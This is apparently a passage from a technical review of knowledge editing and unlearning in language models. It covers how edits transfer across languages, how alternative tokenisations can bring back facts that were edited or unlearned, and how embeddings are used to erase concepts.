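*BABELEDITS* (Green, Gaschi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that covers 60 languages and several names for each subject. The paper also introduces an editing method that relies on a list of each subject's names in all these languages. When one of the names appears in a prompt, the method applies the same small, learned adjustment to the vectors of its tokens. Green, Gaschi and colleagues found this more effective than earlier methods, but because the list supplies the synonyms, the result doesn't show that an edit made under one name carries over to the others without such a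 list.

The benchmark does deal with another reason edits seem to fail, which is mistranslation. Earlier datasets relied on machine translation of isolated names, and Green and colleagues found that it could turn the country Turkey into the German word for the bird. A model that gives an edited fact about the country should not repeat it about the bird. They also list translating 2006 into Thai as 2549 as an error, but that is the same year in the Thai calendar, so a model might reasonably be expected to treat the two as synonyms.

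### Whether the edit arrives and whether it points the right way

To investigate why edits fail to transfer between languages, Verma and colleagues calculated the share $a$ of ROME's edit that reaches a translated prompt, using the same formula as for an English synonym. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average share for English edits was 0.21 in German, 0.09 in Chinese, 0.025 in Hindi and 0.015 in Urdu. The German share was higher in earlier layers, reaching about 0.4 near layer 12, but the Hindi and Urdu shares stayed below 0.08 throughout.

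The effect on answers follows roughly the same order. ROME itself is a poor guide here, because its English edits in that layer made the new answer more probable than the old one only 50.8% of the time, even in English. AlphaEdit worked much better:

| Language of the question | New answer more probable | Average shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | 7.86 |
| German | 89.6% | 4.63 |
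| Hindi | 58.7% | 0.29 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 0.18 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 0.16 |

The middle column makes the results for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese look better than they are. A shift of 7.86 multiplies the odds of the new answer by about 2,600, while a shift of 0.29 multiplies them by only 1.3. Most of the passes in these three languages would probably have happened without any edit.

In Gemma-3-4B, a smaller Google model, AlphaEdit's English edits had large effects in every language, moving the log-odds by between 6.1 (in Chinese) and 12.6 (in German). But Urdu edits moved the log-odds by 12.8 in English and only 1.9 in Urdu. The edits more likely disturbed the model in some general way than passed a fact from one language to another, since a fact passed from Urdu to English would hardly be expected to have an effect six times larger in English.

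Verma and colleagues argue that a small share is only part of the problem. Let $r_1$ be the change that an English edit makes to the layer's output, and $r_2$ the change that an edit made directly in the other language would make. They split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part perpendicular to it, $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_\perp$. An English edit delivers $a r_1$ to the translated prompt, so it misses $r_2$ by

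$$\frac{\|r_2 - a r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - a)^2 + \frac{\|r_\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

Raising the share can reduce the first term but not the second. With their averages for Chinese ($\gamma = 0.297$, $a = 0.086$ and a relative length of 0.966 for $r_\perp$), the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.93. They conclude that the perpendicular part is the main obstacle. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact reduced the length of the perpendicular part by only 0.09 to 0.14.

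But the perpendicular part is also large for English paraphrases, and ROME's edits generally carry over to those. On 21 facts, its average relative length was 0.72 for an English paraphrase, compared with 0.83 for a German translation, 0.92 for Urdu, 0.94 for Hindi and 1.03 for Chinese. An edit evidently doesn't have to reproduce the change a direct edit would have made, because many different vectors can lead to the same answer. The size of the total gap also correlated only weakly (between 0.11 and 0.22) with how much worse the English edit did than a direct one.

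In a more informative experiment, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that a subject's vectors became more alike across languages. The share for Hindi rose from 0.025 to 0.62, but the success rate of ROME's English edits in Hindi hardly changed (49.6% to 50.2%). The success rate rose from 46.7% to 59.2% in Urdu and fell from 72.6% to 61.2% in German. So a larger share is not enough by itself to make English edits work better in another language, at least for edits that were weak to begin with. Repeating the experiment in a layer where ROME works well in English would be a fairer test. Verma and colleagues say their results don't rule out shared representations across languages.

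### When the model answers in the wrong language

The new value has to produce a different word in each language. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model write "London", and in a Hindi sentence the same vector has to produce the Hindi spelling. An edit could therefore apply to the right subject and still fail the test if the later layers produce the English "London". An early study of multilingual editing, *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (2022), avoided this problem by always expecting the answer in the form used in the edit.

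In-context editing has the same problem, although it changes no weights. In *BMIKE-53*, Nie, Shao and colleagues (2024) gave models a new fact in English and asked about it in 52 other languages. When the prompt included eight worked examples, Llama3.1-8B's answers to CounterFact questions overlapped with the correct answers by 73.9% on average. Scores were lower for languages with non-Latin scripts, whether or not they were Indo-European, and language family made no significant difference.

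Nie and colleagues trace much of this to models that answer in English when the question is in another language. The test marks such an answer wrong even if it names the right thing. In a Latin-script language, the English spelling is often also the correct one, so the English answer is marked correct. Part of the advantage of shared scripts therefore comes from the scoring. Tests of weight edits that require an exact answer in the second language may have the same bias, and rescoring them to accept answers in either language would show how large it is.

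### The same letters in different tokens

*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) tests edited and unlearned facts by keeping every letter of the prompt and changing only how the text divides into tokens. "Toothache", for example, could be one token or two. Across five models and six editing and unlearning methods, 38.6% of alternative splits brought back the old answer.

This result may reveal more about how models store facts than a failed translation does. When an edit fails in Hindi, the model might have learned the fact separately from Hindi text. But Baser and colleagues note that models train only on the standard split, so a model has had no chance to learn a separate copy of a fact for an unusual split. If the old answer comes back, the model must have learned it through the ordinary tokens, so the edit can't have fully rewritten the original record. It either added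 an override or changed only part of what the model uses to answer.

The result also suggests that edits are tied more closely to particular tokens than learned facts are. The model can reach the old answer from a token sequence it never saw in training, while the edit fails on the same sequence. This fits poorly with the view that the model's original knowledge consists only of associations between specific tokens, though the argument is weaker when the new tokenisation keeps most of the usual tokens. The figure combines editing with unlearning, so it may not hold for ROME or MEMIT in particular.

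### Erasing concepts from token vectors

Before the first layer, a model looks up each token in a table of starting vectors, called embeddings. Locate-then-edit methods don't change this table. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested whether the table contains some of the knowledge that other methods miss. They wanted to erase all of a model's knowledge about a concept such as Harry Potter, rather than replace one fact.

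Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into features, each shared by a small set of tokens. Tokens such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" might share one. It then selects the features $F$ that belong to the concept and subtracts them from the embedding $e_t$ of each token $t$ that uses them:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is a feature's direction, $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of it the token contains, and $\delta$ sets the erasure strength. The change affects at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept.

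Suslik and colleagues tested 18 concepts with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EMBER alone reduced accuracy on the erased concept to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same embeddings left accuracy at 76.9%, so the larger drop depends on removing the right features, not just on disturbing the tokens. CRISP, a method that changes feed-forward layers, reduced accuracy to 36.9% alone and to 26.9% with EMBER.

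Fine-tuning the models on a few paragraphs about the erased concept led to a larger difference between the methods. Accuracy recovered to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods, but only to 35% when EMBER was combined with a feed-forward edit based on the same kind of feature.

On open-ended questions, adding EMBER to CRISP raised accuracy on the erased concept from 4.8% to 10.8%, although the aim was to lower it. Accuracy on similar topics also rose, from 43.4% to 56.0%, so CRISP alone may have scored lower on the erased concept partly because it suppressed a wider range of answers.

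Suslik and colleagues take their results as evidence that embeddings hold part of a model's knowledge about a concept. But the facts may instead be stored in later layers, and changing the embeddings may stop the model from recognising the names it uses to look them up. One could test this by asking the model about Harry Potter in Russian, using tokens that EMBER hasn't changed. If it still answered correctly, the facts would have survived the erasure.

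Changing one token's embedding has no direct effect on a synonym made of other tokens, so an edit to embeddings has to include the synonym's tokens too. But features shared between words like "Hogwarts" and "wand" show that token vectors contain information about which words belong together. Information attached to particular tokens can therefore still reflect some of their meaning.
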